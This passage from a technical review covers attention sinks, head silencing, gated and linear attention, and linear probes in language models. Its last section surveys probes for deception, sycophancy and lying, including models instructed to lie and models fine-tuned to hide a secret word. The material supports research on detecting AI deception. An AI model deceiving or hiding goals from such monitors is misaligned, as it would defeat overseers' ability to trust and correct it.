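Sandoval-Segura and colleagues silenced only the heads that appear to do nothing, rather than cutting off whole layers. They tested this on MMLU, as described earlier, and on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). The table gives the average share of heads they could silence while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original.

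| Test | Silenced by weight on the first token | Silenced by the best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |

The right-hand column is somewhat optimistic, because it uses whichever measure did best for each model on that test. Even so, a strong sink is clearly an unreliable sign that a head is idle. For the chat version of OLMo-2 7B, the method based on the first token picked mostly late heads on MMLU but many early ones on PIQA. Picking heads by the average length of their output gave much more consistent selections.

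A head's importance can also depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that silencing the head that is idle on Wikipedia articles made Llama 2 7B's predictions much worse on code from GitHub.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, are more confident that sink heads are redundant. They removed heads one at a time from three models, and removing a strong sink head hardly ever changed MMLU accuracy. The strongest sinks were concentrated in the deeper layers. They then silenced the strongest sink heads permanently, without retraining. The next table compares average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that require a written-out answer. All the GSM8K results are with 12.5 per cent of heads silenced.

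| Model | Multiple choice, before and after | GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% (12.5% of heads silenced) | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% (12.5% of heads silenced) | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.6% → 69.4% (25% of heads silenced) | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% → 63.1% (25% of heads silenced) | 49.1% → 44.5% |

Qwen3-4B lost less than one point on multiple choice but more than half of its accuracy on GSM8K. This is hard to reconcile with Sok and colleagues' description of these heads as dumping grounds for unneeded attention. At least some of the heads must contribute something that multiple-choice tests don't measure.

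Each head could still contribute little. A written solution depends on hundreds of predictions, rather than the one needed for a multiple-choice answer, and one bad token can make everything after it wrong. In a 200-token solution, an extra 0.5 per cent risk at each token of a mistake that ruins the answer would be enough to cause the drop in Qwen3-4B. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested only single predictions for this reason, so their 12 per cent isn't an estimate of the share of heads that could be removed from a chatbot.

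Neither group tested a model with more than 14 billion parameters. The larger Llama 3.1 models have a higher share of strong sink heads, but that doesn't mean more of their heads are dispensable.

### Fetching a name late in the stack

The opposite approach is to allow access to a piece of information only in certain layers and see whether the model can still use it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, did this with Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Their prompts state a name and then ask for it, as in "Einstein is my friend" followed by a question about the friend's name. To restrict access to a window of layers, they proceeded in three steps:

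1. They ran the prompt up to the start of the window and copied the vector at the name's position.
2. They put this vector into a second prompt, which had a different token in place of the name, and ran it through the window. The last token could attend to the name only there.
3. They copied the last token's vector at the end of the window into a fresh run of the second prompt, and let the model answer.

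Throughout, the other tokens of the prompt could not attend to the name's position, so they could not relay the name.

Windows of 8, 10 or 12 layers in the first half of the stack never produced the right name, but windows in the second half often did. With 8-layer windows, success peaked around layer 20, dropped steeply around layer 24 and then partly recovered. With 12-layer windows, success was highest near the end of the stack. He and colleagues conclude that two separate groups of layers in the second half retrieve the name, and that the layers between them contribute little.

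Removing access to the name gave a matching result. Cutting attention to it in eight layers at a time did little harm in the first half of the stack. The most harmful cuts were just above the middle and at the end, while cuts near layer 24 caused almost no failures for four of the five prompts.

This intervention is more precise than deleting a start marker. He and colleagues set a weight to zero after softmax had computed it, so the weights on all other tokens stayed the same. Removing "ferry" from the earlier example in this way would take away only that word's 4.3 per cent share of the weighted sum. The weights on the remaining words would not increase, whereas they do when a sink is removed. Inflated weights are therefore not a plausible explanation for the failures.

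### Why the late layers need the context

The late layers did not retrieve the name well on their own. In the first set of experiments, retrieval succeeded more often when layers outside the window could attend to the name's position, even though the position held a different token in those layers. Early attention to that position seems to prepare the later retrieval without carrying the name itself.

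The words around the name also matter. When He and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the name but let the last token attend to everything, the model often identified the right person but in the wrong words, such as "George" for "Orwell". For two of the five prompts, it mostly gave a wrong name or none. When asked which of four listed items was a person's name, it answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In these two prompts, the late layers' attention to the name had fallen sharply. Restoring the last token's original attention weights made the model name the right person again in almost every case.

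The surrounding words therefore help direct late attention to the name. Letting them attend to the name in only two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

However, the surrounding words mostly did not hold the name in a form the model could use. When the last token could attend to them but not to the name, almost all the answers were wrong. Adding a true and specific description after the name, such as "a physicist" for Einstein, led to more correct answers, though most answers were still wrong. A false description or the vague "a human" hardly helped.

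This is direct evidence against a common summary, at least for names. If attention had given every token the same summary with the name in it, the last token could have recovered the name from any of them. Instead, the name stayed mostly at its original position until late heads copied it to the last token. The experiment doesn't rule out a readable state, because a linear probe might find traces of the name that the model doesn't use. It also doesn't show what happens to a property such as tone, which many words share and which attention could build up gradually.

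How late attention fetches a word may depend on how much processing the word still needs. To name a capital, a model must fetch the country early enough to look up the capital in the layers above, but a name that only needs copying can arrive just before the model produces it. This could reconcile the late group of layers with the swap of "Italy" and "France", which had no effect in the upper third of the stack.

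He and colleagues' results also come from one trained model, and late attention need not work the same way in others. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with moderate cuts to the upper layers' view of the prompt, it remained competitive at finding information in long texts with a model fine-tuned without the cuts. Lower layers can evidently do much of this work if trained to. Without such training, a few late heads can be essential for one retrieval even though many other tasks can be done without most late attention. This is quite different from even spreading, in which every late-layer token would draw on the whole text whether or not it was relevant.

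## Training experiments: models built without sinks

Removing a sink from a trained model damages the heads that relied on it, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the model comes from wider mixing or from the damage. A model that never forms sinks has no such dependence. If sinks limit mixing, such a model should either mix more or limit mixing in some other way. Researchers have trained many of these models by changing the training texts, the normalisation, the size of the heads or the attention formula.

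### The length of the training texts

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens for each model. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts, as the over-mixing account predicts. But all the models reached similar validation losses, so the near absence of sinks did not visibly hurt the model trained on the shortest texts.

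They also trained models of the same size on 30 billion tokens, with a context length of 2,048. These runs differed in whether a start marker always came first and in whether tokens could attend to unrelated documents packed into the same text.

| Training | Tested on | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed start marker | Text alone | 65% | 2.70 |
| Start marker always first | Marker and text | 91% | 2.69 |
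| Start marker always first | Text alone | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No start marker, attention only within a document | Text alone | 28% | 2.67 |

A model trained without a fixed marker performs well without one. The jump to 7.56 therefore reflects a dependence the model learned in training, not a general need for the marker. The other three rows have nearly the same loss with sink rates from 28 to 91 per cent, so the sink rate is a poor measure of how well a model predicts.

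Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that maximum length had almost no effect on the sink rate in models with 7 billion parameters. The rate was 42 per cent at 256 tokens and 46 per cent at both 1,024 and 4,096. The two groups' results could both be correct if most of the increase happens at very short lengths, though their models also differ in size and training data.

Changing which positions counted toward the training loss did reduce sinks. When only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted, the sink rate fell to 13 per cent and perplexity stayed at 10.1. With positions from 2,048 to 6,144, the sink rate fell to 5.8 per cent. This fits poorly with the over-mixing account, because these models learned to predict only from long contexts, where over-mixing should be the greatest danger. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on short contexts creates most of the need for sinks, which is consistent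 with their view that sinks steer heads toward nearby words.

Another possible explanation is that idle heads in these models spread their attention evenly. Such a head writes noticeably different vectors into tokens 5 and 6, but almost the same vector into tokens 3,000 and 3,001. Because an even average is nearly constant late in a long text, it could serve the same purpose there as a sink. If so, these models would draw on their context more evenly than any others discussed so far. The entropy of their attention would show whether they do, but Sun and colleagues do not report it.

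### Sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

The same group changed one part of the 7B model at a time, training most versions on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the main results.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
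| DynamicTanh instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Gate from the hidden state, one value per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate from the hidden state, one value per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate with learned values that ignore the input | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 on | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Extra normalisation rescales a block's output before it enters the residual stream, so no block can add an enormous value. DynamicTanh squashes each channel separately, so a huge value in one channel cannot shrink the others. That shrinking is how a spike makes a token's key constant. Both changes remove most of the spike but leave the sinks. According to Sun and colleagues, the DynamicTanh model still uses the first token as a fixed reference point, but through a different mechanism.

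The last row shows the reverse, a spike ten times the usual size with few sinks. The spike is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high sink rate. The spike also does not require a particular kind of feed-forward block. When attention blocks replaced all the feed-forward blocks, the model had a sink rate of 74 per cent, and its largest activation, 637, built up gradually over several layers.

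Smaller heads weaken sinks. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that these heads have too few dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Lost capacity could account for part of the effect in the table, because 32 heads of dimension 8 make a much smaller attention block. But the sink rate was still only 11 per cent with 512 such heads, which restore the total dimension.

They also describe the sink rate as a sign of healthy training, since badly chosen learning rates tend to lower it. But when they trained without learning rate decay, the sink rate rose from 46 to 57 per cent even though perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.7.

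In standard models, the spike erases most of the information a full stop has collected from the preceding text. With extra normalisation, sinks form without spikes, so a full stop that becomes a sink might keep that information and pass it on to every later token. None of these measurements would detect this effect on mixing.

### Three ways to let a head write little

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output by a gate with values between 0 and 1:

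$$o_i' = \sigma(W_g\,\tilde h_i)\odot o_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The gate depends on the normalised vector $\tilde h_i$ of the attending token, so it can differ from token to token, like the implicit gate that a sink provides. The attention weights still add up to one, but when the gate is nearly closed, their distribution has little effect on the output.

The extra 1 in the denominator of softmax, described earlier, works without a separate gate. A learned sink logit generalises it by replacing the 1 with $e^s$, where each head learns its own number $s$. If $z_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$, then

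$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{s}+\sum_m e^{z_{im}}} = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_m e^{z_{im}} - s\Big)\cdot\frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}$$

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equality. The right-hand side is ordinary softmax multiplied by a gate, which closes when the head's scores are low compared with $s$. Setting $s=0$ gives the extra 1.

In the ferry example, the five words after "The" have scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. With a learned logit of $s=4$, the gate is 0.134, the same share that these words received when "The" had a score of 4 and acted as the sink. The learned logit replaces "The" as the sink. With $s=0$, the gate would be 0.894, so the head would need scores well below zero to output almost nothing.

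OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use this design. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that they discard the attention weight that goes to the learned sink and do not rescale the rest. Such a sink has no value vector, so it adds nothing, whereas a first-token sink adds a short, nearly constant vector. If that vector is useful, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone's results suggest, a learned sink cannot fully replace the first token.

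This may be why the first-token sink can survive alongside a learned one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested learned sinks like those in gpt-oss. The new sinks absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. The final model leaves out the learned sinks, partly for this reason and partly because they add parameters and complexity.

A head can also write little if its attention weights don't have to add up to one, as in the ReLU model described earlier. When Ran-Milo trained such a model, it was about as accurate as the softmax version and put almost no weight on the first token.

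### Which gates remove the sink

Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for each token. They trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The activation column shows the largest value in each layer, averaged across layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
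| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On head outputs, per channel | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On head outputs, per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On head outputs, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On head outputs, same for every input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

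The gate in the last row adds as many parameters as the most effective gate and also responds to the input, but it can reduce a head's output by at most half. With this gate, the sink stays almost as strong as in the model without a gate. This is strong evidence that models use the sink to keep a head's output small, since the sink disappears only when they have another way to do so.

The gate also has to depend on the attending token. A gate on the value vectors scales each token's value vector by the same amount for every token that attends to it, so it cannot turn off a head's output for one attending token and not for another. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found the same in their 7B model, where the sink rate was 41 per cent with gates computed only from a token's position and 31 per cent with gates computed only from its original embedding.

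The lower perplexity is weak evidence that sinks are harmful. The gate that never falls below 0.5 leaves the sink in place, yet it still gives nearly half of the improvement from 6.026 to 5.761. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinearity that a gate adds between two linear maps. In the 7B models, the most effective gate lowered perplexity only from 10.1 to 10.0.

Gating may work differently in very small models. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* could not reproduce its effect in models with about a million parameters, though this is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

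*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) suggests why a gate shrinks spikes as well as sinks. In training, each token sends a correction back to the values it attended to, in proportion to the attention weight. A sink therefore receives corrections from nearly every later token, and earlier work proposes that spikes form in response. A gate scales down each correction. In a model with the architecture of Pythia 410M and no gate, the correction to the first token's value was on average 25 times as large as the correction to other tokens' values. With a gate, it was about 6 times as large, and the largest activation fell from 320 to 67. Both changes fit the explanation, but they could also both follow from the weaker sink.

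### Sinks in the open models of 2026

Learned sinks have spread mainly to models with many sliding-window layers, in which a token can attend only to the most recent part of the text. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *InfiX-V1* (2026) both describe models with the gpt-oss design. In a sliding-window layer, later tokens soon can no longer attend to the first token, much as when Xiao and colleagues evicted it from the cache, so it makes sense to build in a replacement.

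The MiMo developers found that, with learned sinks, models that mix sliding-window and full-attention layers improved enough to match or surpass models with full attention in every layer. The InfiX-V1 developers' model still got worse when three of every four layers used sliding windows, but they largely made up the loss by giving those layers more key and value heads. Gated attention with more query heads brought no obvious gain over this change.

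Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 use output gates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use gated global attention, and that the model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks. With 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model when its weights were released in July 2026, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

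*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes another way of limiting what a token can attend to. The model compresses the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries, and each token attends only to the entries that score highest in a preliminary selection. When a text has more entries than the selection admits, such a layer cannot draw evenly on everything before a token. Neither can a sliding-window layer when the text is longer than its window. The design of these models therefore rules out claim (a) for many layers.

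### Models that mix linear and softmax attention

The other 69 layers of Kimi K3 use linear attention, as do three of every four layers in Qwen3.5 and in the model described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). A linear attention layer does not compare each token with all earlier ones. It keeps a matrix $S$ of fixed size, updates it at every token and reads from it with the token's query. In a basic form,

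$$S_t = F_t\,S_{t-1} + k_t^\top v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t\,S_t$$

where $F_t$ determines how much of the old matrix remains. No weights have to add up to one, so a layer can write nothing simply by producing a small output. The matrix is also a literal running summary of the text so far, available to every token. But each token reads it with its own query, so the outputs can differ as much as the queries do, and claim (b) does not follow.

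In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that in models that mix linear and softmax attention layers, spikes grow just before each softmax layer and shrink afterwards. In models with one softmax layer in every 12, the sink token's largest activation within a run of linear layers came immediately before the next softmax layer at least 99.4 per cent of the time, for all five types of linear attention tested. The spikes persisted more between softmax layers when those layers were more frequent. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the average activation between spikes was 18 per cent of the spikes' height with one softmax layer in 12, and 78 per cent with one in three.

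To test whether softmax attention causes this pattern, the group trained small models with a single softmax layer at different depths, and the spike moved with the layer. This is better evidence than any comparison of finished models that the spike is tied to softmax attention rather than to some general need of deep networks. The spikes also affect performance, since deleting only the four largest values before each softmax layer lowered average accuracy by 22 to 64 per cent, depending on the model.

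Output gates on the softmax layers made the spikes much smaller but did not eliminate them. Qwen3.5, which has such gates, shows the same pattern, and Qiu and colleagues' gated models also still had activations of around 94.

Most of the mixing in these hybrids may happen outside softmax attention. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, states that removing the linear layers multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the softmax layers multiplies it by about 82. The comparison is uneven because there are three times as many linear layers, and removing any large part of a trained model also does damage unrelated to mixing. Still, a low sink rate in the softmax layers would describe only a small part of how such a model moves information.

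### Does mixing widen when the sink goes?

Most of these papers do not measure how much context the late layers mix. Barbero and colleagues report only sink rates and losses for the models they trained, and they ran their word-change test only on Gemma 7B. Sun and colleagues also report the size of the spikes, but that does not measure mixing either.

In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues compare the average absolute value of the attention output before and after the gate. It fell from 0.71 to 0.05, which is close to the level in the model without a gate. With no sink to absorb attention weight, the heads gather a lot from ordinary tokens, and the gate then cuts the average size of their output by about 93 per cent. On this evidence, a gate limits the heads' output about as much as a sink does.

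An attention map is therefore even more misleading for a gated model than for an ordinary one. It would show 95 per cent of the weight on tokens other than the first, which looks like extensive mixing, but it would leave out the gate that follows.

Attention outputs of equal size could still contain different amounts of context, because without a gate, part of the output is the sink's constant vector. If the ungated model resembles Llama 3.1 8B, where the first token supplies 14 per cent of the attention output, replacing that part with context would increase the context's contribution by about a sixth. The effect on a token also depends on the length of its residual stream vector, which Qiu and colleagues do not compare between the two models. Gating could increase mixing modestly, but a large increase seems unlikely.

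Kim and colleagues split the attention output of a gated 1B model into separate patterns across tokens. The gate kept 4.7 per cent of the energy of the patterns most closely tied to sinks and 4.4 per cent of the energy of those least tied to them. Energy is the square of length, so both groups kept about a fifth of their length. The gate therefore shrinks the whole output, not just the part tied to sinks.

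They also measured the effective rank of the output, which, like the stable rank described earlier, is higher when tokens receive more varied additions. It rose after gating, even when the calculation included any vector common to all tokens. The gated output therefore varies more across tokens than what the heads gathered, whereas a common summary would require it to vary less. However, effective rank does not measure how far information travels, since it would also be high if each token attended only to itself.

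Removing the sink also does not make the attention weights even. In the last layer of Qiu and colleagues' gated model, attention concentrates on individual tokens more strongly than in the model without a gate. This suggests that removing the sinks from an ordinary model would not simply reveal attention spread evenly over the other tokens.

Long-context tests give less direct evidence. At 32,000 tokens, the longest text length used in training, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ungated model 79.5 on RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks. After Qiu and colleagues stretched the position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the sink adapts poorly to the altered encoding, while the gate is unaffected. That would explain the gap even if both models mix context equally widely.

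The missing experiment would be easy to run, because Qiu and colleagues have released 1B models with and without a gate, and Kim and colleagues have already used both. One could change a single word in a text, as Barbero and colleagues did with Gemma 7B, and measure how far the other tokens' vectors move in each model, relative to the vectors' length. If the change spread equally far in both models, the gate would have taken over the sink's role in limiting mixing. Damage could not explain a difference, because neither model would have had a sink removed after learning to depend on it.

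## Probes: whether a response-level state can be read from any token

Every late-layer token could hold information about the whole answer even if attention outputs in the late layers are small, because the information could have arrived in earlier layers. Linear probes test this directly. The evidence is stronger for states that the prompt determines, such as an instruction to deceive, than for states that depend on one part of the answer, such as whether the answer is true.

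### Training a probe, and what an average hides

To train a probe for deception, researchers collect answers labelled deceptive or honest, run the model on each, and record a token's vector $h$ at one layer. They then fit a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{deceptive}) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

matches the labels as closely as possible, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A simpler method sets $w$ to the average deceptive vector minus the average honest one. The usual measure of success on new texts is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random deceptive answer a higher score than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

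Most studies average probe scores over an answer's tokens or report only the best token. An average can be high for different reasons. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens whose scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Deception could raise the average by 0.4 either by raising one token's score by 20 or by raising every token's score by 0.4.

| How the tokens carry the state | AUROC of the average | AUROC of a typical single token |
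|---|---|---|
| One token, raised by 20 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| All 50 tokens, raised by 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

In real texts, the scores of neighbouring tokens vary together, so averaging usually helps less than this, but the ambiguity remains. Reporting the best token doesn't resolve it either, because that shows the state is readable somewhere, but a claim about *any* token depends on the worst one.

### Scores at different positions

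*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compares probes that read only the last token with probes that combine all tokens, in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Which kind works better depends on the state. For high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do serious harm, the probes that combine tokens reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on a new set of conversations, while the last-token probes reached 0.69. For sycophancy (agreement with a user's false claim), a last-token probe did best, reaching 0.88 on new arithmetic questions, and probes that took a plain average over tokens did worst. The sycophantic and candid replies in this dataset share a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging dilutes the difference.

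The deception results include the clearest case of a state that can be read from a single token. The 27 pairs of scenarios mentioned at the start have identical answers and differ only in the system prompt. On these pairs, four of the five probes scored above 0.95, including one that read only the answer's last token. The other last-token probe, trained on the same vectors with a different method, scored lower, so whether a state can be read from a token may depend on how the probe is trained. The paper does not give scores for the other positions. On a second test set, where the answers also differ in wording, no probe scored above 0.71.

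*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) examined every position, but used written descriptions instead of linear probes. One model was trained to describe another model's hidden state in words, and a judge model decided whether each description mentioned the state of interest. The study covered 4.7 million vectors from four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using one layer per model, about two thirds of the way up.

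| What the description had to mention | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in the input | 13–25% |
| Obedience to instructions in the input | 68–86% |
| Lying or concealment | 1–2% |
| A secret word that the model had learned to hide | 16–30% |

The rates in the second row are high partly because of the judge's question. The prompts in that dataset tell the model to guard an access code, so a model that simply guards the code also counts as obeying an instruction.

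Lying is the closest of these to a response-level state. In Gemma 3 27B, 3.3 per cent of positions in lying replies produced a description that mentioned lying, compared with 0.4 per cent in honest replies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 4.5 and 0.6 per cent. Two thirds of all the Llama descriptions that mentioned lying came from the system message, which often contained an instruction to lie.

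These figures understate what a probe could find. A description is only about 130 tokens long and mostly covers the text around the token, so it can leave out a state that the vector contains. The figures are still evidence against the idea that lying is a prominent part of every token's vector.

In their earlier paper on truthfulness, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) report probe scores for several positions in the same answers. They let models answer questions freely, trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct, and chose the best layer separately for each position. The "answer word" is the part that determines whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

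| Position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| End of the answer word | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The last token of the question comes before the answer, so a probe there predicts whether the model will answer correctly. According to Orgad and colleagues, probe scores fall after the question, peak at the answer word and rise again near the end. The last token of the response can attend to everything before it, yet in Mistral it gave a worse score on trivia than the end of the question did. If attention in the late layers gave every token the same summary of the answer, the tokens after the answer word should score about as well as the answer word. In Llama, they nearly do on trivia but not on maths.

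For a similar reason, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the common practice of probing only the last token. This practice assumes that the model carries the signal to the end of a statement. The paper instead recommends methods that find the relevant position for each statement.

### Punctuation as a gathering point

Some tokens with little meaning of their own hold more context than the words around them. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's hidden states. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns. A noun is a clue to the topic, so a decoder guessing from the word alone should have produced the opposite order. The decoder combined hidden states from all layers, so the result doesn't show which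 layers added the context.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model uses the information stored at punctuation tokens. They found a direction in the vectors of Pythia 2.8B that separates positive from negative sentiment, and removed it at chosen tokens in film reviews that the model had classified correctly.

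| Where they erased the sentiment direction | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 100% |
| At commas only | 82% |
| At all tokens | 62% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the commas accounted for almost half of the loss. The model could also find the sentiment at other tokens. Full stops also became more important with distance. In short stories about who likes parties, swapping the value vectors at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping those in the sentences before them. The ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each sentence.

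Models differ a good deal in how much they rely on punctuation tokens. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles and set token vectors to zero at one layer at a time. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma. The GPT-2 figure may overstate the role of punctuation, because each puzzle ends with a question mark. If the model gives its answer from that last token, the token must hold the answer in the top layers, regardless of where the other information is.

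In another experiment, they copied the vector of the first full stop from one text into another and checked whether the model's answer then followed the source text. The effect peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2 and DeepSeek and was negligible in Gemma. When a full stop does gather information from its sentence, it apparently does so well before the late layers.

### Probe accuracy by depth

Probes tend to work best near the middle of the model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near 50 per cent in the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined slightly later. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) probed the last token before the answer begins to predict the output the instructions called for. Accuracy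 rose steeply in the early layers and again peaked near the middle. The next table gives the best layers from this second paper and from *Probing and Steering*.

| State | Model | Best layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Instructed output | Llama 3.1 8B | about 14 of 32 | 44% |
| Instructed output | Gemma 2 9B | about 21 of 42 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59% |
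| High stakes | Llama 3.1 8B | 20 of 32 | 62% |

Probe performance can stay close to its peak across many layers. For deception, AUROC on held-out training data was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and the paper picked the earliest of the best layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models. Their classifiers for multiple-choice questions and film-review sentiment worked best on layers between 25 and 75 per cent of the model's depth. On 32 other tasks, which use hidden states to compare, sort or retrieve texts, these layers did 10 to 20 per cent better than earlier or later ones. They don't say which tokens the classifiers read, so these results only compare layers.

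Most of this range falls within the phase where the same group finds strong sinks and little mixing. The two findings are compatible because a state that arrives in the first few layers can stay readable without further mixing, as in the earlier construction with the word "dishonest". Heads that remain active during the sink phase can also add to that state.

In the deception test with identical answers, the probe read layer 12 of 32. Information about the system prompt must have reached the answer tokens by then, so attention in later layers cannot explain the result. The later peaks for sycophancy and high stakes are harder to interpret. *Probing and Steering* suggests that these states are more complex and take more layers to compute, but active heads in the middle layers could also still be bringing in part of the evidence.

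In the same paper, adding a probe's direction to a transcript's tokens changed the model's verdict on that transcript most in layers 11 to 15 for deception and in layers 6 to 10 for the other two states, about ten layers below where probes read them best. A token's vector therefore seems to affect the rest of the model most before the state is most readable in it. This fits the earlier finding that models tolerate frozen token vectors in the upper layers.

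Probe accuracy can decline near the top even when the state is still present, because the late layers add a lot of information about the next word, which can make an older component harder to find with limited training data. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also applied each model's own output layer to its intermediate vectors. Perplexity fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the top, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly improved until about halfway up. A probe can thus read a state long before the model can express it.

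### What else a successful probe could be reading

A probe that works at a late-layer token could owe its success to any of the following:

- **Early mixing:** attention delivered the state in the first half of the stack, and the residual stream kept it.
- **Late mixing:** attention delivered it in the second half.
- **Local word cues:** the probe responds to the word at that position.
- **The token's own computation:** feed-forward blocks worked out the state from information that the token already had.

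Boxo and colleagues' results by depth suggest that their probe did not rely on the identity of single words. Word identity is readable from the first layer, so a probe that used it should do well there, but theirs performed close to chance. Other cues need only a little context, such as whether a reply repeats what the user said. Both sycophantic replies and honest replies to users who are right do this. *Probing and Steering* therefore included honest agreements in its training data, but did not check whether its probes could tell them from sycophantic ones.

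The secret words in Torrielli and colleagues' study are an example of a state that doesn't have to come from the text. Fine-tuning had taught each version of a model to hide one of the words "moon", "ship" or "snow". When all three versions were given the same prompts, the descriptions named a version's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. The text was the same, so the difference must come from the weights. The fine-tuned weights could therefore have produced the word at each position without any attention to other tokens. A hidden goal or a trained-in persona might be readable at many positions for the same reason.

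A probe can also detect a different property from the one it is named for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers truth probes trained only on tasks where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The true answer is then always the answer the task prescribes, so the probe may have learned to detect either. When the task is to deceive and there are only two possible answers, the prescribed answer is the false one. A probe that scores 0.37 as a detector of truth then scores 0.63 as a detector of the prescribed answer, so the low score would not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

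*The Trilemma of Truth* includes an example in which truth probes gave confident scores at words like "the" and "of", before the statement contained anything that could be true or false. Confident scores at every token are therefore weak evidence that every token carries the state. To show that a token carries it, the scores at that position have to separate true texts from false ones.

### Blocking attention and probing again

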